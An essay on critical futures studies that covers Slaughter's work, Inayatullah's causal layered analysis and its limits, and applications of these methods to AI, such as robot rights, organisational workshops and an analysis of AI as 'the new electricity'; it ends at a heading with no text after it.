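# Critical futures studies and the worldviews behind images of AI futures

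## What is critical futures studies, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Futures studies is the study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the assumptions people make when they describe them. Its practitioners, usually called futurists, extrapolate trends, poll experts and write scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, not necessarily a forecast. Critical futures studies is a smaller strand whose practitioners examine the worldviews and the power behind pictures of the future, and mostly leave forecasting to others. Richard Slaughter, a British futurist, founded the strand in the early 1980s. In the 1990s, the political scientist Sohail Inayatullah developed its best-known method, causal layered analysis.

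Critical futures studies examines images of the future, the shared pictures of what is coming that guide what people do now. In *Stumbling towards the light*, a retrospective on four decades of work, Slaughter (2021) describes the image that surrounded people who grew up in the rich West after the Second World War, in which life could be good and the future was open. Slaughter read about Dan Dare, Pilot of the Future, in a boys' comic. According to Slaughter, the way of living that Americans perfected in the 1950s had no built-in limit on growth, and nobody noticed for decades. People acted on this picture even though nobody had issued it as a prediction that could be checked against events.

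When a society takes a possible future seriously, forecasters estimate how likely it is and critical futurists mainly study why people believe in it. These are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

### Three ways to study population

Inayatullah (1998), in *Causal Layered Analysis*, sorts futures research into three overlapping kinds. Empirical researchers try to predict the future, aim to be disinterested, and treat language as a neutral means of description. Interpretive researchers compare the meanings that different people give to the same facts, hoping for mutual understanding, and think language colours what it describes. Critical researchers think language helps to make the reality it describes, so they examine the categories it uses. Their task, in Inayatullah's word, is to "undefine" the future.

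Inayatullah uses population as his example. An empirical researcher forecasts how many people there will be. An interpretive researcher, by his definition, would compare what a growing population means to, say, a finance ministry and a farming family. A critical researcher asks why anyone forecasts "population" rather than speaking of "people" or "community", and why growth rates get more attention than levels of consumption. Inayatullah also asks how the practice of counting people has changed the way they think about time, each other and the state.

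What a population forecast measures affects which remedy seems obvious. If the concern is births, the problem lies in countries with large families and the obvious remedy is family planning, but if the concern is consumption, the problem lies in rich countries, whose citizens would have to live differently. The demographer who chose to count births may not have meant anything by it, but someone made that choice before the forecast began. Inayatullah argues that states and religious institutions have considerable power over which choices come to seem natural.

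Inayatullah looks for such choices with tools borrowed from poststructuralism, a body of theory associated with Michel Foucault about how ways of speaking determine what counts as knowledge. One tool is deconstruction, in which the researcher takes a text apart and asks who gains from it, who is silenced and which future it favours. Another is genealogy, the history of how a term such as "population" became important and through which debates. A third is distance, which the researcher creates by writing a scenario that makes the present look strange. Other civilisations are also a good source of distance. Inayatullah reports that in workshops outside the West, the familiar image of the future as a fork in the road rarely made sense to participants. People from Asia and the Pacific instead offered a tree, a woven carpet, a coconut, or a car with a blindfolded driver.

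None of this affects whether the forecast is accurate. A reader can accept every point and still want to know how many people will be alive in 2060, and a census will show whether the demographer was right. Inayatullah does not deny this. He prefers research that uses all three kinds, starting with data, adding the meanings people give to the data, and then placing both within structures of power. He also thinks a technique can serve more than one kind of research. For example, futurists normally use emerging issues analysis to predict problems before most people have heard of them. They have used it to identify the rights of robots as an issue, and thinking about robot rights can lead people to see human rights, too, as the outcome of particular political fights.

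### Slaughter's ranking by depth

Slaughter came to the field as a schoolteacher. After six years in Bermuda, he returned to Britain, took a sociology unit on "Alternative Futures" at Lancaster University, and stayed for a doctorate. *From Critique to Cultural Recovery*, José Ramos's monograph on Slaughter and Inayatullah, dates the decisive change in Slaughter's thinking to his doctoral years, 1978 to 1982. He came to see futures studies as a jumble of ideological interests that its practitioners had mostly not examined. He thought forecasting in particular had helped to support the status quo. It could do so because anyone who extends a trend has to hold other things fixed, and it is easy to hold the existing social order fixed without noticing.

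Slaughter published the core of the thesis in 1984 as "Towards a Critical Futurism", in three parts, in the Bulletin of the World Future Society, an American association. In *Asleep at the wheel*, Slaughter (2008) recalls thinking that almost no one else would have considered it. His own organisation's catalogue, Foresight International's *Papers 1984 – 2000*, summarises the three parts. The first called for futurists to re-evaluate their key assumptions. The second questioned whether accepted notions of science were a suitable model for futurists, and looked at the ideology in their work. The third dealt with cultural bias and the selection of values and goals, and ended with a "central project" for the field.

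The word "critical" had two meanings from the beginning. Riedy (2021), in *The critical futurist*, finds both in the doctoral thesis: constructive critique, and the emancipatory commitment of critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy whose members study social arrangements to free people from them. Any forecaster could accept constructive critique as a form of quality control, but one who only wants to be accurate has no particular reason to share the political aim of emancipation.

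Slaughter titled his 1989 review of a decade's work "Probing beneath the surface", and the phrase became his shorthand for critique as a method. In a paper on critical futures study and worldview design, Slaughter (1991) ranks futures work by depth. The shallowest level is pop futurism, which takes existing social relations as given and expects science and technology to produce the future from outside them. His example is Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock*. The next level is problem-focused work, which identifies a problem and looks for solutions without questioning what everyone takes for granted. Here he puts *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study by Meadows and colleagues of what happens when growth continues on a finite planet. Critical work goes deeper by comparing assumptions and paradigms across cultures, as Hazel Henderson did in *The Politics of the Solar Age*. The deepest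 level is epistemological work, which examines the ways of knowing that people bring to the future. In a table in *Beyond the Mundane*, Slaughter (2004) merges the last two levels into one that covers discourse, metaphor, myth and worldview. He also notes there that pop futurists seldom ask "What stays the same?"

*The Limits to Growth* ranks low for depth, but Slaughter's own forecast closely resembles the one Meadows and colleagues made in it. In 2021 he restated his view that industrial societies have been heading for "overshoot and collapse" and that humanity is on a collision course with the planet's natural systems. The ranking measures how far authors examine their assumptions, not whether their forecasts are accurate, so a work can rank low and still, in Slaughter's judgement, be right about what is coming. Critical futurists who warn of catastrophe therefore need the empirical work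 as much as anyone.

### The two futures everyone already knows

Slaughter (1998) complained in *Futures beyond dystopia* that most stories and serious scenarios fall into one of two groups. In one, growth continues and humankind sets out for the stars. In the other, which he calls the "Terminator Two" future after the film, civilisation falls to machines, war and decay. He regards the second as the flip side of the first, since both come from the industrial idea of progress. Together they form a "binary future", a default frame that writers and futurists use without noticing it.

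He lists the themes that recur within the frame. Technology drives social change, large corporations hold power, and the Western worldview displaces other worldviews. The environment has deteriorated, and humanity can escape into virtual worlds or off the planet. Change keeps accelerating while people lose their sense of meaning.

Slaughter argues that formal methods do little to expose assumptions, because someone can extrapolate a trend or run a Delphi study (a structured poll of experts) without questioning whether economic growth can continue forever. He cites a 1997 *Wired* article that postulated a global "long boom". He thinks science fiction had become almost as narrow. In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, people can use nanotechnology to build an island for a child's birthday party, yet the characters want the same things people want now. Slaughter makes a similar objection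 to Damien Broderick's non-fiction book *The Spike*, which he says describes only the outer world. The book is about a time when technical change, including artificial intelligence and the copying of minds into computers, outruns human understanding. Slaughter also rejects the idea that humans are a transitional species that should make way for machines. He addressed AI directly in a 2024 paper.

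This is literary criticism of two novels and a handful of other works, and Slaughter does not count how often his six themes appear across the genre. He finds the dark images plausible. After reading *The Diamond Age* and William Gibson's *Idoru* together, he felt he had been immersed in fragments of "our own likely future", with almost no privacy, a spread of surrogate worlds and growing corporate power. He objects to the images because people who cannot picture a different future will not try to create one.

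Slaughter's remedy is to supply other images of the future, attractive enough to act as "magnets". He suggests thought experiments in which the Western worldview is defective, cutting-edge technologies are secondary to what matters most to people, or an ethic of "enoughness" has replaced endless growth. Whether an image can pull a society towards the future it depicts is an empirical question, and he offers no case in which one did.

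### "Remember to include the interiors"

These arguments rest on Slaughter's view, stated in the 2021 retrospective, that worldviews, cultures and values are "every bit as significant as technique and technology" as causes. He sums up four decades of work in the advice to "remember to include the interiors", meaning what goes on inside people and cultures. His first paper for the journal *Futures*, in 1987, traced the nuclear threat to "developmental pathologies" in people and organisations rather than to the technology or rogue scientists. John Naisbitt had popularised the term "megatrends" in the early 1980s for large changes under way in the United States and elsewhere. Slaughter thought such trends had at least as much to do with the observer's way of seeing as with external events.

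Riedy gives a more concrete example from his own career. As a doctoral student, he was building an engineering model to show that running Australia on renewable energy was technically and economically feasible. He began to doubt the value of the exercise because proving feasibility might not make it happen. People contest the future politically, and his model did not account for that. The example supports a modest version of Slaughter's claim, that a forecaster who leaves out values and interests will miss some of what decides the outcome. The stronger version, that values and interests count for as much as technology, would need a way to weigh the two against each other, and Slaughter does not propose one.

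From 1998 onwards he looked for a framework that would make room for both, and found it in the work of the American writer Ken Wilber. Wilber divides reality along two lines, inner from outer and individual from collective, which gives four quadrants. Slaughter adapted them in 1999 for environmental scanning, the routine search for early signs of change. Riedy lists the four worlds that a futurist should then scan:

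| | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal meaning and purpose | Capability and behaviour |
| Collective | Cultures and shared meanings | The physical world |

For population, the table would include a woman's own hopes about children, the number she has, her culture's idea of a family, and the total a demographer counts. Slaughter called the resulting approach integral futures. Slaughter and Jakonen (2025), in *Integral foresight and human futures*, still justify it by saying that earlier futurists overlooked "half of reality".

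Few futurists followed. In 2009 Slaughter led a survey that sorted the field's work by method, social interest and Wilber's quadrants. Riedy reports that it found little critical or integral work and poor quality control. According to Futures Garden's *Literature on Critical Futures Studies*, the media scholars Goode and Godhe published an article in 2017 to revive critical futures studies.

Some of those who took an interest were not convinced. Marcus Anthony (2006), in *Not-So-Integral Futures*, asked whether the approach was as integral as its supporters claimed, after watching them at a conference at Tamkang University in Taiwan in November 2005. He concluded that they should honour the philosophy they professed and keep it at a level that outsiders could follow. Slaughter (2007), in *Reflections on Marcus Anthony's Not-So-Integral Futures*, replied that he had been at the same event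 and remembered it differently. He welcomed critique as the "life-blood" of disciplined enquiry, but said that critique has a discipline of its own and that Anthony's account fell short of it. Anthony (2007), in *Creating New Spaces for Transformation*, answered that Slaughter had misread a partly light-hearted essay about one conference. He said he had written it mainly out of guilt that he and others there had not engaged more closely with a guest, the physicist Michio Kaku. The exchange is evidence about how some integral futurists behaved over a few days and does not test the four quadrants.

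A more serious worry came from practitioners with ties to Swinburne University in Melbourne, where Slaughter had set up a master's course. In *A Challenging Conversation on Integral Futures* (Floyd, Burns and Ramos, 2008), a three-way conversation from early 2006, Ramos warned of a "model monopoly", in which researchers arrive with a framework so complete that it overpowers what local people know about their own situation. Ramos added that nothing could be integral if there was only one integral theory. Floyd defended abstract models as helping people see the limits of their own context, so long as they remember the models are partial.

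Wilber's scheme is prone to the problem because it has levels as well as quadrants. The quadrants are a checklist of places to look, but the levels are stages of development, so using them involves judging who has got further. In *Theory and practice in transformation*, Inayatullah objected that Slaughter and Riedy had ranked integral futures as more evolved than causal layered analysis, and had lost the plurality of ways of knowing that he considers the strength of futures studies. Riedy has since conceded much of this. He writes that he and Slaughter were too quick to force other methods into Wilber's quadrants and levels when they worked on the 2008 special issue of *Futures*, and he now calls some of that work a misstep.

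## How does causal layered analysis work, and what are its limits?

Inayatullah heard Slaughter present his ranking of futures work, from shallow to deep, at a conference in Budapest in 1990 and thought futurists could turn it into a research method. He and a colleague, Tony Stevenson, first presented the method on a course in Bangkok in 1993. In his 1998 article, *Causal Layered Analysis*, Inayatullah examines a single issue, such as traffic or university enrolments, at each level in turn.

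Causal layered analysis (CLA) rests on the assumption that how people frame a problem affects which solutions they consider and whom they expect to act. Inayatullah wants people to leave a workshop with futures they had not thought of before.

### Foucault's questions and Sarkar's layers

Inayatullah took the critical side of the method from Foucault, who saw his own work as opposed to method, and turned it into five tools. He uses three of them to question population forecasts: deconstruction (who gains, and who goes unheard?), genealogy (how did this become an issue?) and distance (what makes the present look strange?). With the fourth, "alternative pasts and futures", an analyst asks whose version of history people accept and which vision of the future helps to keep things as they are. With the fifth, "reordering knowledge", the analyst asks how people of another civilisation or gender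 would sort the same things, and whom the present sorting leaves out.

An analyst who used only these tools would end up with many rival accounts side by side and no reason to prefer any of them. To avoid this, Inayatullah drew on the teaching of P. R. Sarkar, an Indian spiritual teacher who drew on Tantra. Sarkar held that the mind consists of layers, from the body through the conscious mind to three layers of superconscious mind. Inayatullah took from him the idea that accounts of an issue can also be arranged in layers.

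The two influences do not fit together easily. A strict follower of Foucault would say that every ordering of knowledge came out of some past struggle and that none is deeper than the rest. Sarkar believed that going deeper brings a person closer to the truth. In 1998 Inayatullah wrote that CLA does not privilege any layer. The futurist Peter Bishop later objected that its users treat deep values as better than surface facts. In a 2009 handbook chapter, also called *Causal Layered Analysis*, Inayatullah granted that CLA places a "higher" value on depth, but said that analysts should keep moving up and down the layers. He thinks people who stay at the level of worldviews, without checking them against events, end up with conspiracy theories.

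### Bangkok's traffic at four layers

The litany is the public description of an issue through trends, figures and headlines, which are often exaggerated and rarely connected to one another. People who meet an issue only in this form tend to feel helpless, or to ask why the government does nothing. At the social causes layer, analysts explain the figures through economics, politics and history. They might attribute population growth to a lack of family planning, for example. They may question the data, but they accept how the issue is framed.

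At the worldview layer, analysts also question the terms used to describe the problem. They look for assumptions that would persist no matter who was in charge, such as what a family is for or how much power women should have. Inayatullah argues that "overpopulation" becomes a problem only once someone has decided to see people as consumers of resources, which is a stronger claim than the name "causal" suggests. The myth or metaphor layer contains the stories and images that give the worldview its emotional force. Behind a population policy, an analyst might find a wish to care for the less fortunate, or a fear of teeming masses of foreigners.

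Inayatullah also says where each kind of account usually appears, what sort of solution goes with it, and who is supposed to act:

| Layer | Usual source | Kind of solution | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | News reports | Short-term measures | Governments or corporations |
| Social causes | Opinion pieces and policy institutes | New policies and partnerships | The state together with other groups |
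| Worldview | Fringe journals | A change of outlook, followed by long-term action | Ordinary people and voluntary associations |
| Myth or metaphor | Artists and mystics | A new story or image, which planners can rarely design | Leaders and artists |

The 1993 course, which UNESCO and the World Futures Studies Federation ran, included a workshop on Bangkok's traffic. At the litany layer, participants described the problem as traffic and the pollution it caused, and the solution was to hire transport planners as consultants. At the social causes layer, they blamed a lack of roads, and the solution was to build more and get mobile phones in the meantime. A group that stopped there could have written scenarios about where the roads should go.

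At the worldview layer, the participants argued that Thailand's model of industrial growth had caused the trouble. Wealth was in the city, and colonialism had left a "Big City Outlook", the belief that the city was better and rural people were idiots. They proposed decentralising the economy so that people would not feel they had to leave home. At the myth or metaphor layer, they called for new leadership and new images of what it means to be Thai, based on self-reliance, farming and the country's mixture of cultural traditions.

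The workshop gave people a reason to ask why everyone wants to live in Bangkok, a question that a consultant hired to improve the roads isn't asked to consider. It did not show that the deeper answers were better. Decentralising the economy might take decades and do little for the traffic, and Inayatullah reports no attempt to estimate its effect. In the 2009 chapter, he adds that participants favoured Singapore's integrated transport planning for the short term. They therefore left with several possible remedies on different timescales, and someone would still have had to find out which worked.

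### From layers to scenarios and policies

Inayatullah recommends doing CLA before writing scenarios. In his usual eight-step workshop, CLA comes fourth, after participants have mapped trends and emerging issues. They then write scenarios, choose a preferred future, work backwards from it to the present and decide on action.

His population example shows why the order matters. He suggests that a group that sees the problem as overpopulation will imagine Asians overrunning the rich countries, the rich countries turning into fortresses, or family planning succeeding. A group that sees the problem as women's lack of power will write instead about women entering public work, or about local economies in which a dense population is an asset. The first group would not reach the second group's scenarios by varying the birth rate.

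Each layer also produces a different kind of scenario. Scenarios at the litany layer are practical, those at the social causes layer deal with policy, and those at the worldview layer differ in basic values. At the myth or metaphor layer, a scenario may be a poem or a picture. For city parking, one scenario adds spaces above or below ground, another has people work from home, a third allocates spaces by lottery instead of by wealth, and a fourth does away with cars. Futurists can also use CLA after writing scenarios, to check that each one has visible features, a working social system, a dominant worldview and an underlying story.

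In a 2017 guide, also called *Causal Layered Analysis*, Inayatullah explains how to put an issue back together after taking it apart, a step he calls reconstruction. The group chooses a new metaphor, often from another worldview, and asks what systems and policies would support it. It finishes with a new litany, which can be a headline or a measurable target. In one project, the metaphor for librarians changed from "keepers of the collection" to "innovators in the gardens". At the level of systems, the new metaphor meant experiments with 3-D printing, holograms, and mobile and peer-to-peer libraries.

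Inayatullah starts from the metaphor because he thinks a policy will fail if the people who carry it out believe a different story. A national bank planned to set up a centre of knowledge excellence. When its staff exchanged stories about knowledge, they realised they thought success depended on whom you know, not what you know. Inayatullah concluded that the centre would have become dysfunctional over time. That is plausible, and useful for a bank to learn before spending the money. But an anonymous staff survey might have revealed the same belief, and he does not compare the two methods.

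### Where the method struggles

Inayatullah concedes several limits in the 1998 article. CLA does not produce forecasts, so he advises combining it with other methods. A group can spend so long questioning the problem that it never designs a policy. Sorting ideas into layers may dampen newcomers' imagination. He also says the method is too difficult for some empiricists, who want every claim to be true or false, and for relativists, who accept that accounts differ but deny that some are deeper than others.

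He later added that people who benefit from the current system will find CLA uncomfortable, because an analyst will expose their interests. Some of them no doubt do, but an empiricist with no stake in the system can still object that nobody has said what evidence would show an analyst to be wrong about a layer, and calling the method difficult or uncomfortable does not answer that objection.

In 1994, Inayatullah ran a seminar on falling enrolments for the education faculty at Southern Cross University in Australia. The participants began by hoping for more government scholarships and ended by comparing the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge. Senior managers later tried the same exercise on a cut in government funding, in the workshop that Inayatullah found most difficult and least satisfying. At the litany layer, they discussed how to change the government's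 mind, or hoped that Labor would win the next election. At the social causes layer, they looked for other sources of money. At the worldview layer, they talked about the shift from knowledge as something sacred to education as training for a global economy. They struggled with the last step, which was to rethink money itself.

Inayatullah's two reasons are that it was hard to see money in layers and that everyone in the room owed their job to the administrative and capitalist way of talking he was asking them to step outside. The managers did produce four scenarios: the collapse of Australia's university system, a university aligned with industry, a virtual university, and a return to core Enlightenment values. They agreed they wanted a mixture of the last two.

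If people's jobs were the obstacle, causal layered analysis (CLA) works worst where participants have the most to lose, which is where a critic of vested interests would most want it to work. Alternatively, the managers may simply have had a budget problem, and asking where else they could get money may already have been the most useful way to look at it. CLA has no step at which a group can decide that an issue has no deeper layers worth exploring.

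### Would two analysts find the same layers?

There seems to be no published test comparing how two analysts, working separately, sort the same material into layers. Inayatullah's own accounts suggest that they might well disagree. He placed the "Big City Outlook" at the worldview layer in 1998, but at the myth layer in the 2009 chapter, which describes the same workshop in almost the same words.

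In the 2017 guide, Inayatullah acknowledges that people often confuse these two layers. He advises treating the fourth layer as a metaphor, perhaps a proverb, and politely stopping anyone who starts to explain one at length. Adam Cowart, who has taught CLA at the University of Houston, reports that students find the distinctions between narrative, metaphor and myth "muddy". He proposes splitting the fourth layer into metaphors, the images that hold a group's thinking together, and myths, the older and slower-changing archetypes beneath them.

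Kai-jie Tang, a doctoral researcher at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thinks the word "myth" causes trouble in Chinese. One translation, *shénhuà*, literally means stories about gods, and the other, *mísī*, means confused or misguided thoughts. Inayatullah instead defines a myth as an unconscious assumption about how the world is or should be. He rejects the idea that a myth is a falsehood, so *mísī* conveys the meaning he wants to avoid. Tang collected examples of what Inayatullah calls myths, such as "Doctor knows best", and asked five Taiwanese friends with postgraduate degrees whether they were *shénhuà*. Four saw no connection. The fifth said yes, but said she was using a Western idea of myth. Most preferred the ordinary Chinese word for "belief".

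Tang's argument does not depend on the five friends, who are a small sample. He proposes replacing "myth" in Chinese with two terms, "core belief" and "heroic myth", because he thinks myths guide people's actions in a way that many workshop metaphors do not. In May 2024, a man who disarmed a knife attacker on the Taichung metro said he had drawn courage from the hero of a Japanese anime series. By contrast, when members of international police departments call their organisation "a toothless tiger", they describe their predicament, but the phrase does not guide their actions. If Tang is right, an analyst who writes down a vivid metaphor may not have found anything that shapes how people act.

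In *The shining*, a 2026 paper on philosophy and futures studies, the philosopher Veli Virmajoki raises this problem for every layer. He asks how anyone knows that the layers found in a project structure people's thinking. An analyst usually has interviews or texts, and needs a reason to conclude from them that a particular myth shapes a worldview, which in turn limits the futures people can imagine. Virmajoki wants the method's users to say what would count as evidence for these links. He does not reject the method, and he accepts that nobody should judge it by its predictions.

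People apply CLA so differently that knowing someone used it reveals little about what they did. Kajol Khetan, a student whose report appears in *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023), used it to build a website for finding coffee shops, with five layers that included the user interface and the flow of data. *The Affective Domain*, a study of a programme for new physical education teachers, cites Inayatullah's method, and its analysis began with counting words.

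Since 1998, Inayatullah has answered all such worries by saying that debating exactly where an idea belongs "defeats the purpose of the layers". He intends the layers to provoke new thinking, and if a discussion does not fit them, he says the group should make up other categories. This is a good answer for a workshop. As long as the people in Bangkok noticed their contempt for the countryside, it did not matter to them whether it was a worldview or a myth.

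The reply is less convincing when an analyst publishes a finding about other people. An analyst who writes that a policy rests on a particular myth is making a claim about what its supporters think, and they can fairly ask how the analyst knows. Inayatullah partly accepts this in the 2017 guide, where he says academic work needs far more rigour than a workshop. He suggests interviewing the people concerned and using surveys to find out which metaphor resonates most with them. That would show whether people recognise the story, but not whether it influences what they do.

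### Does it change decisions?

CLA has many users. *Two Decades of Causal Layered Analysis* (Wahab, 2024) analysed 292 articles and conference papers about the method from 2000 to 2022, tracking their topics, authors and journals. Those figures show how much researchers have written about CLA, but not whether using it changes anyone's decisions.

Inayatullah wrote in the 2009 chapter that case studies showing CLA to be a more effective tool for making policy "have yet to be completed". He also called for research on whether it improves scenario work. If a later study has measured its effect on decisions, it is not easy to find.

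The available evidence is testimony, mostly from people who ran CLA workshops. Debbie Terranova led a two-hour session on the ageing workforce for managers at Brisbane City Council, without telling them that they were using CLA. She assigned each table a generation, from the under-22s to the over-57s, and asked its members to speak as people of that age. She reports that the discussion became broader and more positive. For example, participants saw that older staff who did not want to learn new techniques might be glad to pass on what they knew. She had no comparison group, so role play alone might have had the same effect.

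In *Metaphors in futures research*, Inayatullah, Izgarjan and colleagues describe a case that comes closer to a changed decision. An organisation that saw itself as a "scorekeeper", merely counting things, adopted the story of the "trusted expert" after a CLA session. One of its first steps was to publish data it had kept secret. Inayatullah, who tells the story, says a new metaphor also needs new measures and incentives, or people will dismiss it as "just talk". The release of the data is an observable result, but he does not say whether the organisation was already planning it. An organisation that hires a futurist to help it change may have been about to change anyway.

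Inayatullah also argues for deeper analysis by pointing to shallower policies that failed. He cites Paul Wildman's work on Aboriginal deaths in custody in Australia, which found that most official recommendations dealt with what to do once people were in jail, while few reports addressed why they were there. The deaths continued after A$500 million of spending. This is a good reason to look beyond the recommendations, but it does not show that a policy drawn from Aboriginal worldviews, as Wildman wanted, would have saved lives.

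Some of the claims people reach through CLA can be tested without it. For example, Inayatullah says that birth rates fall when people believe their future is secure, and cites the Indian state of Kerala as evidence. A demographer could check whether this holds in other places. To test the method itself, researchers could give the same problem to similar groups, have half of them use CLA and the other half spend the same time on an ordinary discussion, and compare what the groups had done a year later.

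## What have these methods produced when applied to AI?

Inayatullah wrote about AI before he developed CLA. In the 1980s he and Phil McNally were planners for the Hawaii Judiciary, the state's court system, whose futures programme forecast caseloads and studied how proposed laws would affect the courts. They spent some of their research time on whether robots might gain legal rights. McNally and Inayatullah (1988) argued in *The Rights of Robots: Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* that there was a strong possibility of this happening within 25 to 50 years. They added that the Judiciary did not necessarily share their views.

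### Robots in court

Court planners already had some reason to think about robots, because a factory robot in Michigan had pinned a machinist to a safety pole and killed him. Lawyers could treat such a death as an industrial accident or sue the manufacturer for a faulty product. McNally and Inayatullah took a list of other legal categories that judges might apply as robots became more capable from an article by Sam Lehman-Wilzig. A robot might count as a dangerous animal, a slave, a child, a person of diminished capacity or somebody's agent. Lehman-Wilzig thought the change from product to animal would matter most, because a court that treated a robot as an animal would be accepting that it had something like a will.

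McNally and Inayatullah then asked what it means to hold a right, using a test from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who had argued that trees should have standing in court. Under this test, a thing has legal rights if it can bring a case, if the court considers the harm done to it, and if it benefits from the remedy. For example, when a slave owner collected damages because someone had beaten his slave, only the owner was exercising a right.

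The planners McNally and Inayatullah thought Western lawyers would first want evidence that a robot was rational. Other traditions do not require this. Sarkar, whose account of the layers of mind later shaped CLA, held that mind is in all things and would one day enter technology. But McNally and Inayatullah thought robots would gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely during a crisis, and did not expect philosophy to decide the matter.

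Comparing traditions gave a reason to see the limits on who or what can hold rights as a convention, which lawyers had already changed several times. It gave no reason to expect that anyone would change them again for robots. A planner could have worked out sensible liability rules without the comparison.

In *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) called the article he and McNally wrote on robot rights the most ridiculed thing he had written. Hazel Henderson, whose work Slaughter had ranked as critical, agreed to join an internet discussion group as long as nobody discussed the rights of robots. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves lacked human rights, economic rights and rights to their own language. The objection has merit, since a futurist who spends time on one group's future claims has less time for another group's present ones. Inayatullah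 replied that he and McNally had written mainly to show that rights come from legal convention rather than nature. He was still sure that robots would get rights.

The forecast's 25-year mark passed in 2013 without robots gaining legal rights, and its 50-year mark falls in 2038. McNally and Inayatullah wrongly expected computers made from living material to arrive in the early 1990s. Their argument about where rights come from does not depend on the forecast being right.

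### Farrow's studies of AI at work

Elissa Farrow, an Australian consultant on organisational change, applied CLA to AI in a series of studies. Her doctoral thesis, *Organisational Adaptation Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Organisational Futures* (2022), deals with how organisations might adapt to AI, including scenarios in which people play a secondary role at work.

Farrow began with a history, *To Augment Human Capacity* (2019), which covers what she regards as 5,000 years of AI. It combines CLA with a genealogy that draws on Foucault's idea of discontinuity, or breaks in the history of thought. She traces AI to the human drive to extend mental and physical capacity and to gain an advantage. In her account, recent wars, displacement of people, tighter borders and worries about energy have changed the worldviews behind AI, along with the headlines, policies and research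 priorities.

Most policy analysts start from a recent system and ask what it will do to jobs or privacy. In the deeper layers, Farrow also asks what people wanted such machines for, which may help explain why governments fund some uses and neglect others. But a history that starts 5,000 years ago has to include many things that nobody called AI, and the wish for an advantage would explain other tools, such as the plough, equally well.

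Farrow then took this history to a futures conference in Bangkok. *Organisational Artificial Intelligence Future Scenarios* (Farrow, 2020) reports on two workshops with 15 participants in total, three of whom had worked with AI in an organisation. In a 40-minute CLA session, participants imagined a team of humans and AI systems in 2038. The litany layer included robots doing surgery, and the social causes layer included a robot tax and a universal basic income. At the worldview layer, one participant wrote "I care for my AI colleague". The group chose a scenario called "Best Robot Friend Forever" and acted it out. Two people played humans relaxing, and others played their AI colleagues. The AI colleagues beeped and buzzed, and one of them translated.

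The session raised the question of how people would feel when their employer replaced an AI colleague they had come to rely on, which a staffing plan would probably have missed. It also showed how a group can lose sight of a risk. Participants had listed human extinction among their worst cases, and the entries they labelled as myths included "AI lose control" and "Everyone will be unemployed". Inayatullah does not use "myth" to mean a falsehood, but both entries are predictions that somebody would need to assess. The group instead chose the future it liked best. Farrow acknowledges that the friendly conference setting made contributions more optimistic than they might be elsewhere, and that a session with 15 people is not a detailed empirical study.

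In her largest exercise, reported in *Extending the Participant's Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology*, Farrow (2021) asked what AI would not do. She analysed 65 user stories from 110 participants in three workshops. User stories are short statements that software teams use to record what somebody needs from a system. Farrow sorted them by persona (the type of user) and then by CLA layer, and drew from them a set of guiding principles for teams that deploy AI.

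Software teams usually ask what a system should do, so asking about limits was already a change. The layers let a team also ask about the reasons for a limit. Suppose a council officer says that AI will not tell a family it has lost its housing. If the officer is worried about mistakes, a better appeals procedure might be enough. If the officer believes people owe it to each other to deliver bad news in person, no procedure will help, and the team should know that before it builds anything.

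A second article appears to draw on the same three workshops and gives details that help in judging the first. In *Determining the human to AI workforce ratio*, Farrow (2022) describes 90-minute sessions with 70 people from one local government body, 25 people who were mostly technology and project managers, and 15 people at a conference for women in technology. Of the 110, 81 worked in government, which she acknowledges may have biased the results. Before asking participants what AI will be like, she also gave them a working definition which allowed that AI might have "complete sentience by 2040", a strong suggestion that could have influenced their answers.

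For this second article, participants used a futures wheel, a diagram with a change at the centre and its consequences in rings around it. They drew four wheels for each of five kinds of workforce, from one with no AI to one with no humans, and picked out the consequences they most wanted to avoid or encourage. They picked 23 consequences to avoid for the all-human workforce and 19 for the workforce with no humans. Seven of the entries about the all-human workforce concerned the high cost of each transaction. For the workforce with no humans, they feared technical errors, a loss of empathy, and unemployment leading to crime and poverty. The counts show that participants did not treat a workplace without AI as safe, though they do not measure which workforce people preferred.

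"Would not" can mean that AI will be unable to do something, that people will refuse to let it, or that they ought to refuse. An engineer could test the first claim, but the other two depend on politics and values. A team that wants to act on the 65 stories would have to separate these meanings.

### "AI is the new electricity"

CLA can also be done without participants. *The itching back of a cyborg* (Dufva and Slotte Dufva, 2020, *Research in Art Education*) uses it to analyse a slogan, Andrew Ng's 2017 description of AI as "the new electricity". Ng, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, made the comparison because he expected AI to transform almost every industry. Dufva works on foresight at Sitra, a Finnish innovation fund, and Slotte Dufva teaches art education at Aalto University.

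Dufva and Slotte Dufva treated the slogan as the litany. At the social causes layer, they found a story in which technical progress leads to new uses of AI, which make industries more competitive and benefit everyone. The worldview, which they call "capitalism on steroids", assumes that economic growth can continue and that technology cannot be stopped. They found the same assumptions in Michel Servoz's 2019 report on AI and jobs for the European Commission. Servoz warned that resisting AI would only raise the cost of adapting to it. He also discussed a universal basic income, but Dufva and Slotte Dufva point out that his discussion still assumed continued growth and inevitable progress.

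The two Finns ask why the Commission's report treats adapting as Europe's only option, whereas a conventional reviewer would ask whether its proposals would help Europe adapt. Their question is worth asking about any document that describes a technology as unstoppable. But Servoz's warning could still be correct, and testing it would require an estimate of the harm delay would cause.

The bottom layer is the least convincing. Dufva and Slotte Dufva say that the slogan relies on the myth of a panacea. But they also quote the Commission's report as saying that societies handled earlier technological disruptions badly, causing unrest and crises. Someone who believed in a panacea is unlikely to write that. Dufva and Slotte Dufva offer no other evidence that Ng or Servoz holds the myth, and Virmajoki found the same gap in CLA generally.

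They then built two other sets of layers, starting from new myths. In "the eternal cyborg", people merge with technology to live longer and do more. In the other, AI is one part of an ecosystem, and humans depend on it and on much else, as they depend on the bacteria in their gut. They offer both as illustrations of the process rather than answers. They worry that CLA can stop at analysis, so they suggest that people play with an AI tool, such as an app that turns photographs into painted portraits, and discuss how it felt. This exercise is probably the most useful part for an art teacher, since it leads to a discussion of what time and context contribute to a picture.

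### From "Surveillance Monster" to "Partner in Evolution"

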